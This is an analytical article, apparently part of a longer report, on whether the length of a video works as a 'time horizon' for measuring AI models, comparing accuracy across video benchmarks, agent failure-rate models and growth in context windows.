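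The size of the drop also depends on the subject. From short to long videos, Gemini's score fell from 88.1% to 65.1% on everyday life and from 86.7% to 63.3% on artistic performances. On educational videos, it scored 78.3% on short, 70.2% on medium and 73.4% on long ones. These figures are less certain because each category has fewer questions, but length alone is unlikely to produce such different patterns. Perhaps the score drops less on educational videos because a long lecture repeats its main points, while a magic show performs each trick only once.

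On other benchmarks, length has even less effect. LongVideoBench has four groups of videos, lasting 8 to 15 seconds, 15 to 60 seconds, 3 to 10 minutes and 15 to 60 minutes, according to *Enhancing Localized Reasoning for Long Video Understanding via Efficient Segment-to-Video Supervision* (2026). METR points out that GPT-4o's score drops by only 10% from the shortest group to the longest, and that models usually do worse on the shortest group than on the next one. If the drop is ten percentage points, β is about 0.08.

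METR also reports that length barely affects success on LVBench. This is weaker evidence because Wang and colleagues included only videos of at least half an hour, which leaves fewer doublings to compare. Suppose half of the videos were twice as long as the other half. With a β of 0.18, a model that scored 67% on the shorter half would score about 64% on the longer half. With about 775 questions in each half, a gap of three points could easily be due to chance. A β of 0.6 would produce a gap of about 11 points, which would be hard to miss, so the LVBench result is evidence against a steep slope but is consistent with either a shallow slope or none.

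CG-Bench, whose videos last 10 to 80 minutes, shows how the number of frames can look like an effect of length. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o 128 frames per video and grouped its scores by duration:

| Length of video | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 10–20 minutes | 55.6% |
| 20–30 minutes | 53.4% |
| 30–40 minutes | 54.0% |
| 40–50 minutes | 53.6% |
| 50–60 minutes | 50.7% |
| Over 60 minutes | 49.4% |

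The frames are about 7 seconds apart in a 15-minute video and more than 28 seconds apart in a video of over an hour. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o 50 frames instead of 128 from the same videos, which made the gaps about two and a half times as wide. Its score fell seven points, from 53.9% to 46.7%. The score fell six points between the shortest and longest videos, where the gaps became at least four times as wide, so sparser frames could account for that whole decline. The results come from a sample of 1,000 questions, so some of the decline could also be chance.

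### The same question with more footage around it

A better way to isolate the effect of length is to keep the question and its evidence the same and change only the amount of other footage. CG-Bench allows this because people marked the parts of each video that contain the answer, on average about 23 seconds of a 27-minute video. Chen and colleagues tested models once with only those parts and once with the whole video.

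| Who answered | Marked passages only | Whole video |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.2% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 58.3% | 45.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.2% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.1% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3% | 33.4% |

The models lost 13 to 16 points. People lost only two, so they could still find the answer in the whole video. Chen and colleagues argue that a good model should do at least as well with the whole video, since the other parts may contain more clues.

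However, the models also saw fewer frames of the evidence when they were given the whole video. They received 32 frames of the marked passages, or one every 0.7 seconds on average. For the whole video, most received 128 frames, about 13 seconds apart, and Claude received only 50.

A test on people suggests that seeing only some of a video's frames accounts for much of the loss. Volunteers who saw only 128 frames from each video scored 59.9%, about 30 points lower than people who could watch the whole video. The volunteers answered a smaller set of 296 questions about 30 videos, so the comparison is approximate. They still did better than GPT-4o, which suggests that the model also failed to use some of what its frames showed.

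The drop in accuracy from the marked passages to the whole video is consistent with a shallow slope. The whole videos are about 71 times as long as the passages, or just over six doublings. After correcting for the 14% that guessing would score, β is about 0.10 for GPT-4o and about 0.13 for GPT-4o mini, so each doubling lowers accuracy only slightly.

Hugging Face's *TimeScope* (2025) takes the idea further by building the long videos artificially. Its makers spliced one or more clips of 5 to 10 seconds into an unrelated video, such as a documentary or lecture, at random positions. The finished videos last from one minute to eight hours. The questions, all about the inserted clips, are of three kinds:

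- **Finding a clip:** for example, naming the means of transport it shows. One well-placed frame is enough.
- **Combining clips:** two to four clips each show a secret word on screen, and the model has to list the words in order.
- **Following movement:** for example, counting how many times a man swings an axe. The model needs many frames from the same few seconds.

Accuracy fell as the videos got longer, starting at a different length for each model. Simon Willison, a software developer, described the published chart in a July 2025 post. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed near 100% up to 20 minutes, then dropped to 65% at eight hours. GPT-4.1 fell steadily from 95% to 30% over the full range. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, stayed near 100% up to 10 minutes and fell to 40% by three hours.

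These slopes are much steeper than on Video-MME. Even without a correction for guessing, GPT-4.1's β is about 0.43, so TimeScope might well pass METR's rule. The line crosses 50% at about two hours. Raising the eight-hour score from 30% to 35% would move that point to about 2.7 hours. Similar errors caused far larger changes on Video-MME.

One reason for the difference is that TimeScope's questions are easy once a model has seen the clip. Models start near 100% accuracy, so almost all their mistakes come from the added footage. On CG-Bench, GPT-4o got 42% of the questions wrong even when it received only the relevant passage, and more footage doesn't add many mistakes.

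It is less clear that TimeScope measures understanding. Suppose a model accepts at most 256 frames. In a 30-minute video, the frames are about 7 seconds apart, so at least one is certain to show a given 7.5-second clip. The chance falls to 18% in a three-hour video and 7% in an eight-hour video. Accuracy would therefore stay high up to about half an hour and then drop sharply, even if the model understood every frame perfectly.

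The chart for Qwen2.5-VL-7B has roughly this shape. Hugging Face also found almost the same curves for the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL and three sizes of another open model, InternVL 2.5, all levelling off at about the same length. If understanding were the limit, the larger models' curves should level off at a greater length. A shared limit on frames, in the test or in training, would explain the similarity better. Hugging Face says that developers often train models on at most 256 frames, even when they advertise support for more than 10,000.

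Splicing also makes the task artificial. A clip of a man swinging an axe stands out in the middle of a lecture, so it may be easier to find than a moment that belongs to the video. Questions about a real recording of someone's day are often hard because the same kitchen and cup appear hundreds of times.

### More evidence within the same footage

Perhaps video length seems to matter so little in ordinary benchmarks because most of a long video is irrelevant to the question. If so, evidence length should predict difficulty better than video length. METR tested this by running GPT-4o mini on 3,000 CG-Bench questions, because the benchmark's leaderboard does not publish scores by evidence length.

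Each doubling of evidence length lowered the success rate by an estimated 0.87 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 0.3, so there may be no relationship. Converted to a slope and corrected for guessing, the estimate is a β of about 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Even the top of that range is well below METR's threshold.

METR takes this as a sign that video length does not make questions much harder, but its run probably didn't test video length. METR's overall score was 48.7%, which it compared with 48.4% on the leaderboard that Chen and colleagues maintain. That 48.4% is GPT-4o mini's score when it receives only the passages marked as relevant. With whole videos, it scores 32.6%. METR therefore seems to have given the model only those passages, in which case the model did not have to search for them.

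On that reading, the result is good evidence that a two-minute passage is hardly more difficult than a ten-second one once somebody has cut it out of the video. But the same model scores 16 points lower on the same leaderboard when it also receives the rest of the video, so the result doesn't show that the extra footage is harmless.

*ScaleLong* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) varies the scale of the evidence in another way, with questions about the same video at four scales: a clip, a shot, an event and the whole story. It has four to eight questions, at least one per scale, for each of 269 videos, which average 86 minutes. Because the footage is the same at every scale, differences in subject or total length cannot explain differences in scores between scales.

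Across 23 models, accuracy was highest at the shortest and longest scales and lower in between. This U-shape is a problem for any horizon based on evidence length, because a logistic curve can only rise or only fall. A straight line fitted to a U can also be nearly flat, which would hide the effect of scale. This could in principle have happened in METR's run, although most of CG-Bench's passages are too short to cover a whole story.

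Models probably score high on whole stories partly because nearly any selection of frames gives some idea of what a film is about. An event that takes five minutes is harder, since the model needs several frames from the right five minutes and has to connect them. But the kind of question also changes with the scale, so ScaleLong doesn't completely isolate the effect of evidence length. Ma and colleagues also found that giving models more visual tokens improved accuracy at every scale, so the shortage of visual information affects more than the smallest details.

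### A day, a week and a month

Comparisons between much longer recordings can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues tested DeLoVi-S and an earlier search system called MERIT on all three parts of MM-Lifelong, using GPT-6 Luna to write the answers.

| Part | Footage | DeLoVi-S | MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day (game) | 23.6 hours | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| Week (glasses) | 51.9 hours | 42.1% | 37.6% |
| Month (livestreams) | 105.6 hours | 39.3% | 27.5% |

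Both systems did worst on the game, the shortest recording. More footage presumably doesn't make questions easier, so the game must be harder for some other reason. Its scenes may look alike, or its captions may leave out details needed to answer the questions. The month recording has twice as much footage as the week recording, and DeLoVi-S scored three points lower on it and MERIT ten points lower. But the subject also changed, from home life to a man travelling through several countries.

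Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method, DeLoVi-S, helps more as videos get longer, because it is 1.6 points behind MERIT on the day, 4.5 ahead on the week and 11.8 ahead on the month. Comparing two systems on the same recording removes differences in overall difficulty. But with only one recording of each length, the comparison can't rule out that DeLoVi-S is better suited to livestreams. A stronger test would cut the livestreams to 25 and 50 hours and ask the same questions about the part that remains.

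### Which comparisons isolate length

The slopes below are approximate and corrected for guessing, except for TimeScope.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes besides length | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME, short to long videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Test format | Videos, kinds of question, evidence length, frame rate | 0.18 |
| LongVideoBench, shortest to longest group, GPT-4o | Test format | Videos, questions, gaps between frames | 0.08 |
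| CG-Bench, marked passages to whole video, GPT-4o | Question and evidence | Gaps between frames | 0.10 |
| TimeScope, 1 minute to 8 hours, GPT-4.1 | Kinds of question, length of inserted clips | Surrounding video, probably gaps between frames | 0.43 |
| MM-Lifelong, day to month, DeLoVi-S | Search system | Recording and questions | No steady fall |

Only TimeScope and CG-Bench's comparison of passages with whole videos come close to isolating the effect of footage length. Both find that extra footage makes questions harder for models, but neither clearly separates the difficulty of searching a long input from the loss of frames. ScaleLong keeps the footage fixed, so its results are about the scale of the evidence, not the length of the recording.

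To separate the effect of length from that of missing frames, researchers could take one question and its evidence, add more of the same recording around it, and sample every version at the same rate. If accuracy still fell, missing frames could not be the reason. EgoLifeQA allows a similar test for search systems, because its questions come after 12 minutes to 51.9 hours of footage from one person's week. Zhang and colleagues already group these questions by the amount of earlier footage to compare costs. Comparing accuracy across the same groups would show whether more earlier footage makes questions harder when the person, house and camera stay the same, provided that the later questions are not harder for other reasons.

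## Is video length a horizon in the same sense as the length of a task an AI carries out?

For most questions about long videos, video length is not a horizon in the same sense as task length. People can often answer these questions in a fraction of the playing time, models fail only slightly more often as the footage gets longer, and the system rarely has to take more steps for longer footage. Watching a live camera or counting every occurrence of an event is much closer to the kind of task that has a horizon.

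For AI agents, the length of a task serves as a horizon because three things are true of it:

1. It measures human work, as the time a skilled person needs.
2. It predicts failure, since agents fail more often on longer tasks.
3. Success depends on a chain of the agent's own steps, in which a mistake can spoil what follows, so a longer task has more chances to go wrong.

METR's formula does not include the chain of steps, and METR also calculates horizons for multiple-choice science questions. But the chain explains why long tasks are hard and why people take a long horizon as a sign that a system can work by itself.

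### How long people need

Thomas Kwa, who worked on METR's comparison, posted an early draft that treated footage length as human working time. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that people skim. They can jump to the part most likely to be relevant, read the transcript, or play the video at two or three times normal speed. Greenblatt guessed that a practised person would need 5 to 10 minutes for an hour-long video, and perhaps much less.

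Kwa agreed. He estimated that one question about a video of 30 to 60 minutes would take about 3 minutes to answer with a searchable transcript, and longer without one. His estimate covers only that question, and Greenblatt's figure is a guess. The published comparison still used the full length of the video, and METR had found no readily available data on how long people take to answer the questions.

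On the 1h-walk test by Heyward and colleagues, a batch of 27 questions took people 3 hours and 50 minutes, an average of about eight and a half minutes per question, which is within Greenblatt's range. The test has about seven questions per video, so one viewing could help a participant answer several of them. If a batch covered four videos, the footage lasted about four hours and the participant could have watched all of it, so a single question about an unfamiliar video might take an hour. If a batch covered all ten videos, the footage lasted at least ten hours and the participant must have skipped or sped through much of it, so a single question might take only minutes.

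People can save little time on an 80-second clip but a lot on an hour-long film, so the time they need probably grows more slowly than the footage. Using footage length as the horizon therefore probably overstates long horizons by a larger factor than short ones. The factor would be constant only if people always needed the same fraction of the playing time.

Measuring videos by the time people need for them, rather than by their length, could make a horizon more meaningful. Suppose people need 80 seconds for an average short video in Video-MME and 8 minutes for an average long one. The long video has 30 times as much footage but takes people only six times as long. Gemini 1.5 Pro's slope β, which was 0.18 per doubling of footage, would then be 0.34 per doubling of human time, above METR's cut-off of 0.25. The model's 50% horizon would be about 14 minutes instead of 116. The eight minutes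 are an assumption, but METR also says that human times may predict difficulty better than video length does.

On ordinary benchmarks, a video's length only weakly predicts whether a model will fail. METR similarly found that in SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, though one might expect expensive jobs to be harder. METR warns against using either price or video length to measure a model's ability.

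### Why longer tasks are harder for agents

METR suspects that video length matters so little because answering a question about a longer video does not take more basic steps. A question may refer to several moments, but questions about long videos are often no longer than questions about short ones. A longer programming task, however, usually requires more steps. If the agent has to get every step right, its chance of success is the product of its chances on each step.

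The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest model of this. In it, the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in the time a human would take, however far it has already got. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore its half-life, like that of a radioactive atom.

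Ord's curve fitted Kwa and colleagues' data about as well as their logistic curve did. It implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizons were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered the difference between the predicted and measured ratios to be within the margin of error.

Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting through each minute without failing. It completes 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, of one-hour tasks and 0.99¹²⁰, or 30%, of two-hour tasks. Now suppose a question about a video requires five pieces of evidence, and the system has a 90% chance of finding each. It finds all five 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time, whether the video lasts an hour or a week.

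In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the idea of a constant failure rate. A new analysis of METR's data had persuaded him that the rate falls as a task goes on. It used a more flexible curve:

p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

As before, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table compares the question about five pieces of evidence with the two models for an agent that has a 99% chance of success in each minute, and therefore a half-life of 69 minutes.

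| Length of task or video | Agent, constant failure rate | Agent, falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | Five pieces of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55% | 53% | 59% |
| 2 hours | 30% | 38% | 59% |
| 8 hours | 0.8% | 11% | 59% |

The revision makes a large difference for long tasks, but the agent's success still falls with length under both models.

It is also uncertain whether the failure rate falls within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. The longest tasks an agent completes would then mostly be the easy ones. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative, and in METR's data on them, Zhao finds evidence against a constant or falling rate for five leading models on the older set of tasks. This result depends on assumptions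 that researchers cannot check with these data, and on the newer set it changes with how researchers obtained the human times.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) examines the number of steps more directly, using 10,664 agent runs. Success fell as tasks got longer, except where the task was trivial for the model. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant percentage loss per step fit the results best. In the other eight, models did well up to a certain length and then failed abruptly.

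### When evidence gets harder to find

The constant 59% in the example assumes that evidence is as easy to find in a week of footage as in an hour. Suppose instead that the chance of finding each piece is 90% in one hour of footage, 80% in ten hours and 70% in a hundred:

| Footage | Question needing one piece | Question needing five pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 59% |
| 10 hours | 80% | 33% |
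| 100 hours | 70% | 17% |

Footage length now predicts failure, especially on questions that require several pieces of evidence. For questions that require five pieces, the 50% horizon would be about two hours of footage, but it would mostly measure the search for those pieces. A better index could make that horizon many times longer without making the model any better at using the evidence.

Errors in video understanding also differ from an agent's in how they affect later steps. A system that misses the second piece of evidence can still find the third, whereas a programmer's mistake in the first hour can break everything built on it. Some video questions do have steps that depend on earlier ones, such as identifying a person before looking for what they did later, but the number of these steps depends on the question.

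METR explicitly excludes tasks that people can easily divide into independent parts. For example, it does not count solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. It also excludes searching ten million words of text for a few facts, because many people, or copies of a model, could each search a part. DeLoVi-S searches video in this way, using a scoring model that judges each caption separately. Finding a ten-second event in a hundred hours of footage is therefore not a hundred-hour task by METR's rule.

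### Systems that search in several steps

Some video systems work in steps, but the number of steps depends more on the system's design than on the length of the footage. *LongVideo-R1* (2026) reports an average of 10.5 rounds of reasoning per question on the long videos of Video-MME, which last up to an hour. DeLoVi's tree search, DeLoVi-E, averages only 1.9 calls to a language model per question on EgoLifeQA, where a question can come after 50 hours of footage. Zhang and colleagues found that two calls were enough for 86.6% of the questions.

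DeLoVi-E needs so few calls because the scoring model does most of the searching. A week of footage adds days to its tree but no levels. If the language model is not confident in its first answer, it tries again each time the number of evidence passages doubles (2, 4, 8 and so on), so even a long search adds few calls. *VTree* (2026), which also searches a tree, has a fixed limit of five search rounds and four levels.

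These systems can still make errors that affect later steps. If DeLoVi-E picks the wrong day, it can't find the correct window until the wider search begins. If it had a 90% chance of getting each choice right (day, hour and three-minute window), it would reach the right window 73% of the time. But longer footage adds hardly any steps.

*Watching, Reasoning and Searching* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes VideoDR, a test that is closer to the work of an agent. Its 500 questions require both a video and a web search. In one, the system has to recognise a museum from the video, find out online which of the museum's recommended exhibits is closest to the entrance, and give that exhibit's catalogue number. The system cannot watch the video again once it starts searching, so if it misidentifies the museum, every later search may be about the wrong one.

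The table shows results for two models working as agents, and for people with a web browser.

| Questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short videos | 54.3% | 43.8% | 41.7% |
| Medium videos | 47.0% | 40.4% | 37.9% |
| Long videos | 58.3% | 56.2% | 40.9% |
| Easiest for people | 84.8% | 71.4% | 81.7% |
| Middle group | 62.6% | 53.8% | 49.6% |
| Hardest for people | 30.4% | 30.0% | 11.4% |

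On VideoDR, both models do best on the long videos. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues let annotators divide a long video into segments and write a separate question about each, so the evidence may all be in one short passage. Most of the steps needed to answer a question are web searches, and a longer video does not add to those. But questions that are harder for people are also much harder for the models. VideoDR therefore has no horizon measured in footage length, though it might have one measured in human working time.

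Liu and colleagues name "goal drift", in which an agent gradually loses track of what it saw in the video, as a main cause of failure. As part of their evidence, they compare the agent with a setup in which the model first writes notes on the video and then consults them during the search. On the hardest questions, GPT-5.4 scored 2.3 percentage points lower as an agent than with notes, a difference of five questions out of 217. Gemini scored slightly higher as an agent. Errors clearly can carry over in this test, but these differences are too small to show how often they do.

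### When people have to watch everything

The case for treating footage length as a time horizon is much stronger for tasks in which human work and the number of chances to fail both grow with the footage. A guard watching a live camera for eight hours has to work for eight hours, because nobody can skip ahead. If success means missing nothing, a 99% chance of getting through each minute without a mistake gives a 55% chance of getting through an hour, as in the example of the agent.

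Even so, missing something at nine o'clock does not make the guard more likely to miss something at noon. Eight guards could also split the job into one-hour shifts, so it may not count as a long task by METR's rule. It would count if the guard had to connect events, for example by noticing that someone who left a bag in the morning never came back for it.

Exhaustive counting also requires the whole recording. To count how many times someone walks past an H&M in an hour-long video, a person has to watch all of it, though perhaps at double speed. Suppose there are six occurrences an hour and a system counts each one correctly 98% of the time. It would get all six right in a one-hour video 89% of the time, but all sixty right in a ten-hour video only 30% of the time. Several people could count separate parts and add up their results. Adding the results doesn't work if the question is how many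 different shops the person passed, because the same shop may appear in more than one part.

Following something as it changes is the video task most like an agent's chain of steps. In a shell game, a viewer who loses track of the ball at one swap will probably be wrong about every position after it. A viewer with a 95% chance of following each swap still knows where the ball is 60% of the time after ten swaps and 36% of the time after twenty. The difficulty depends on the number of swaps, which need not grow with the length of the video. Many questions about change are easier than this. To say where a bowl is now, for example, a viewer only has to find its most recent appearance.

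Benchmark designers sometimes leave out some of the questions most likely to get harder as the footage gets longer. For example, the annotator instructions in *Encoding and Controlling Global Semantics for Long-form Video Question Answering* (2024) include, under the heading "Avoid Boring Questions", a rule to reject any question about how many times something happens. Rules like this may be one reason why video length predicts failure so weakly.

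### Taking in information and acting on it

In Kwa's early draft, horizons for video, software and several other subjects were roughly 100 times as long as for OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. He guessed that models were good at taking in information from long inputs but bad at acting coherently. Greenblatt thought poor vision and mouse control were a more likely explanation for the short OSWorld horizon.

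The available evidence favours Greenblatt. METR cites OSWorld's developers, who found that more than 75% of 550 failed attempts involved inaccurate mouse clicks, though the agents in those attempts had often planned the steps correctly. METR adds that this may not explain the similarly short horizon on WebArena, where agents use websites and can read the underlying page structure as text. These results date from early 2025 or before, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

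Software tasks also count against Kwa's explanation. They too require coherent action over many steps, so models that could not act coherently should have done badly on them, but in the same comparison models had horizons of around 100 minutes on these tasks.

The apparent horizon for video came from treating an hour of footage as an hour of human work. Video results also don't show that models take in long inputs well. On EgoLifeQA, GPT-5 did much better when it received captions selected by a search than when it received sparse frames from the whole recording.

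### Other ways to measure progress

Where a horizon does not fit, METR suggests reporting the percentage of correct answers instead. This requires no extrapolation and still shows progress on a given test, but it does not show how hard the test is or how much of the score comes from guessing.

Measuring how long people take to answer questions about a video would put video on the same scale as software tasks. Researchers would have to time people on videos they had not seen, preferably with one question per video and the same transcript and search tools as the model. Kwa's three-minute estimate depended on having a searchable transcript, so the choice of tools could change the result a lot.

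Researchers also have to account for people who answer incorrectly. Where METR has data on human success, it estimates the total time spent until one person succeeds. If every attempt takes equally long, this is the time per attempt divided by the success rate. The correction would barely change the times for 1h-walk, where people are almost always right. On VideoDR, where people succeed 40% of the time, it would make the average task two and a half times as long.

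Another option is to count the separate pieces of evidence a question requires, since a system that needs more pieces has more chances to miss one. The count doesn't reflect how hard each piece is to find, so two clear views of a bowl and two glimpses of it in a crowded kitchen would count the same.

Researchers can also measure evidence span, meaning how much video someone would have to search to find all the evidence. Wang and colleagues, who built EgoMemReason, grouped their questions this way and tested Qwen3-VL-8B:

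| Video to search | Tracking and counting objects | Ordering and linking events | Recognising habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8 hours | 28.5% | – | – |
| 8–16 hours | 33.9% | 31.1% | – |
| 16–32 hours | 32.1% | 23.0% | 43.7% |
| Over 32 hours | 30.3% | 13.5% | 37.0% |

Accuracy on events falls by more than half, to about the level of guessing. Wang and colleagues also report that overall accuracy falls steadily from 40.3% in the shortest group to 23.2% in the longest. The 40.3% looks like a mistake, because that group contains only questions about objects, and the model answered 28.5% of those correctly.

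The flat scores for tracking and counting are more surprising, because a person is most likely to need the whole recording for these tasks. The model may be too weak for the span to affect its scores. Wang and colleagues think that such questions mainly expose trouble with fine visual details. A model that cannot recognise the same bowl in two places will fail whether the sightings are two hours or two days apart. The scores of a model that makes fewer of these mistakes might fall noticeably as the span grows.

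## How fast has the length grown, and what does the rate show?

How fast the length of video that models understand has grown depends on how it is measured. The length of the longest recording in a benchmark has doubled about every three months since 2023. Google's stated limit on how much video its models can take in at once has been about an hour for most of the time since 2024. Scores on hour-long videos have risen a lot, but converting that rise into growth in length requires an assumption, and the choice of assumption can change the result more than a hundredfold.

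### The horizon that METR left out

The closest thing to a published time horizon for video is one point on a preliminary chart. In an early draft from 2025, Kwa estimated Gemini 2.5 Pro's horizon on Video-MME at about 5,000 minutes, or more than 80 hours. Greenblatt pointed out that the longest videos in the test last an hour, so the figure had to be an extrapolation, and he doubted that it meant much. Kwa then found that a unit conversion error had made the video figures 60 times too high, and corrected the horizon to 80 minutes.

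Even the 80-minute figure probably reflects the method more than the model. Kwa gave few details of his calculation, but METR's later method for tests with a single score per model, which assumes a β of 0.6, gives similar results. Greenblatt put Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at 85%. Using the average lengths of Video-MME's short, medium and long videos, that score corresponds to a horizon of about 60 minutes with a correction for guessing and about 100 minutes without it. If β is instead 0.18, as it was for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same score gives a corrected horizon of 31 hours.

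Kwa also planned to time himself on some questions, but METR's final post reports no such times for video and leaves video off the horizon chart. METR's page of current estimates covers only software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and nobody else appears to have published a video horizon since.

Without a time horizon, we could still track four other quantities over time: the length of video a model accepts, the length up to which its accuracy stays above a chosen level, its accuracy at a fixed length, and the length of video in the longest benchmark.

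### Footage that a model accepts

Google states its limits in minutes and hours, so its models provide the clearest series. Google Cloud's documentation once listed a maximum of two minutes for Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, which also ignored the sound. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted an hour. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, dates Gemini 1.0 Pro to February 2024 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to May 2024. Based on those dates, the limit grew 30-fold in 14 weeks, doubling about every three weeks, and then stopped growing.

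| Date | Model | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 2 minutes |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 hour |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 hour, or 45 minutes with sound |
| September 2026 | Longest limit on the list | 1 hour, or 45 minutes with sound |

The first two dates are for the models, and the last two are for Google Cloud's documentation, *Video understanding*, which gave the same limits in both years. In 2026, Google Cloud also lists models that accept only much shorter videos, such as one with a context window of 65,536 tokens that accepts about 12 minutes.

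For a while, some models accepted more than an hour of video. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini models add native video understanding*, Gemini Pro could process two hours and Gemini Flash one hour. That fits the context windows in Epoch AI's list, where Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Pro have two million tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash has one million. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better model, but its window returned to one million.

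Users can also get around the limit without changing the model. The GDELT Project, which monitors the world's news media, describes in *LMMs & Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro Watching Television News* how to fit two and a half hours of television into Gemini 1.5 Pro's one-hour limit. Its software picked still frames from a broadcast and joined them into a video for the model. The video covered more television, but with longer gaps between frames.

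In 2026, the stated limit no longer covers every way that Google's models can process a video. By default, they still receive one frame per second in a single pass. Some of Google's smaller models also have an "agentic" mode, in which the model moves around the video's timeline and loads only the transcripts and frames it needs. Google says this uses up to 88% fewer tokens and improves answer quality by about 7% on long videos. In the best case, an hour of video would need about 117,000 tokens instead of 972,000, so a window of one million could cover eight and a half hours. TechDevNotes (2026), a log of changes to developer documentation, records that Google charges for the tokens the model loads in this mode, not for the full length of the video. A limit in hours means little for such a system, because the number of tokens depends mostly on the question.

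### Footage at which accuracy stays high

Accepting an hour of video is easier than answering questions about it, so a better measure would be the longest video on which a model still reaches, say, 80% accuracy. TimeScope, which hides short clips in videos of up to eight hours, could provide this measure. However, its published curves are all from July 2025, so we can use them to compare models but not to measure growth over time. Older tests can't supply the earlier results because, as Hugging Face points out, the most common one inserted still images and mainly tested visual search.

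The length would also depend on the score chosen as the threshold. On TimeScope, a curve through GPT-4.1's published scores falls to 80% at about 13 minutes and to 50% at about two hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score never fell to 50%, so its length at that threshold is known only to be at least eight hours.

Video-MME sorts its videos into three groups by length, so its results give a rough series of video lengths over time. The table shows the longest group on which a system reached each level of accuracy, with the group's average length. The 2024 figures are for Gemini 1.5 Pro with frames only, and the 2026 figures are for the search system DeLoVi-S with GPT-6.1 Sol.

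| Accuracy required | 2024 | 2026 | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 41 minutes | 41 minutes | None |
| 70% | 9 minutes | 41 minutes | About 5-fold |
| 75% | 80 seconds | 41 minutes | About 30-fold |
| 85% | No group | 41 minutes | Undefined |

If the results are about two years apart, the length doubled every five months at the 75% level, every ten or eleven months at the 70% level, and not at all at the 65% level. These rates all come from the same two systems and the same questions.

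The 30-fold growth also disappears if Gemini gets subtitles. With them, it scored 77.4% on the long videos in 2024, so it had already reached the 75% level. This is arguably the fairer comparison, since DeLoVi received a transcript of the speech.

A search tool can produce growth of a similar size without a better answering model. With evenly spaced frames, GPT-5 reached the 70% level on Video-MME's long videos but not on EgoLifeQA, where the average question comes after more than 20 hours of footage. With captions that DeLoVi-S picked, it also reached that level on EgoLifeQA, so its length at the 70% level rose from 41 minutes to more than 20 hours, about 30-fold.

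The opposite can happen when only the answering model changes. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-6.1 Sol in DeLoVi-S raised the score on the long videos from 77.8% to 87.0%. At the 85% level, the older version fails on 41-minute videos and the newer one succeeds. At the 75% level, both succeed, so the length does not change, although the newer version makes about 40% fewer mistakes.

Once a system reaches the chosen level on the longest videos in a test, the test cannot show any further growth. METR avoids part of this problem by calculating doubling times only over the range of task lengths that a benchmark contains, from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. Video-MME would provide little data for this method, because Gemini 1.5 Pro's horizon, extrapolated and corrected for guessing, was already almost two hours in 2024, and no video in the test is longer than one hour.

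### What Epoch AI found for text

Epoch AI has measured both how much text models accept and how much of it they can use. Its data end in June 2025.

A model's context window is the most input it can accept. Epoch AI estimates that the longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023, doubling every 2.4 months. The 90% interval is 10-fold to 50-fold a year. Epoch collected the context windows of 123 models, kept those that were among the ten longest at release, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of their lengths.

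The growth was uneven. In Epoch AI's list, the longest context window rose from 8,000 tokens in May 2023 to two million in May 2024. Over the following year, only Meta's Llama 4 Scout exceeded two million, with ten million. Google's limit for video similarly jumped in early 2024 and then changed little.

For usable input, Epoch AI relied on two tests. Fiction.liveBench measures how well a model follows a story, and MRCR requires it to retrieve a particular passage from a long conversation that contains similar ones. The method has four steps:

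1. For each model and test, fit a straight line that relates accuracy to the logarithm of input length.
2. Find the length at which the line crosses 80%, and discard models for which it is under 50 tokens.
3. If a model has a result on only one test, estimate the other from the relationship between the two tests.
4. Average the two lengths, then fit a trend to the models that were among the ten best when they came out.

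The trend in usable length rises about 3,000-fold a year, but the 90% interval runs from 200-fold to 20,000-fold. That range corresponds to a doubling time of about three and a half to seven weeks. Epoch AI concludes only that usable length is probably growing faster than the length models accept, because its test results cover less than a year and few models have reached lengths above 100,000 tokens.

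| Model | Date | Accepted tokens | Tokens at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,900 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 460 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 million | 2,400 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 877,000 |

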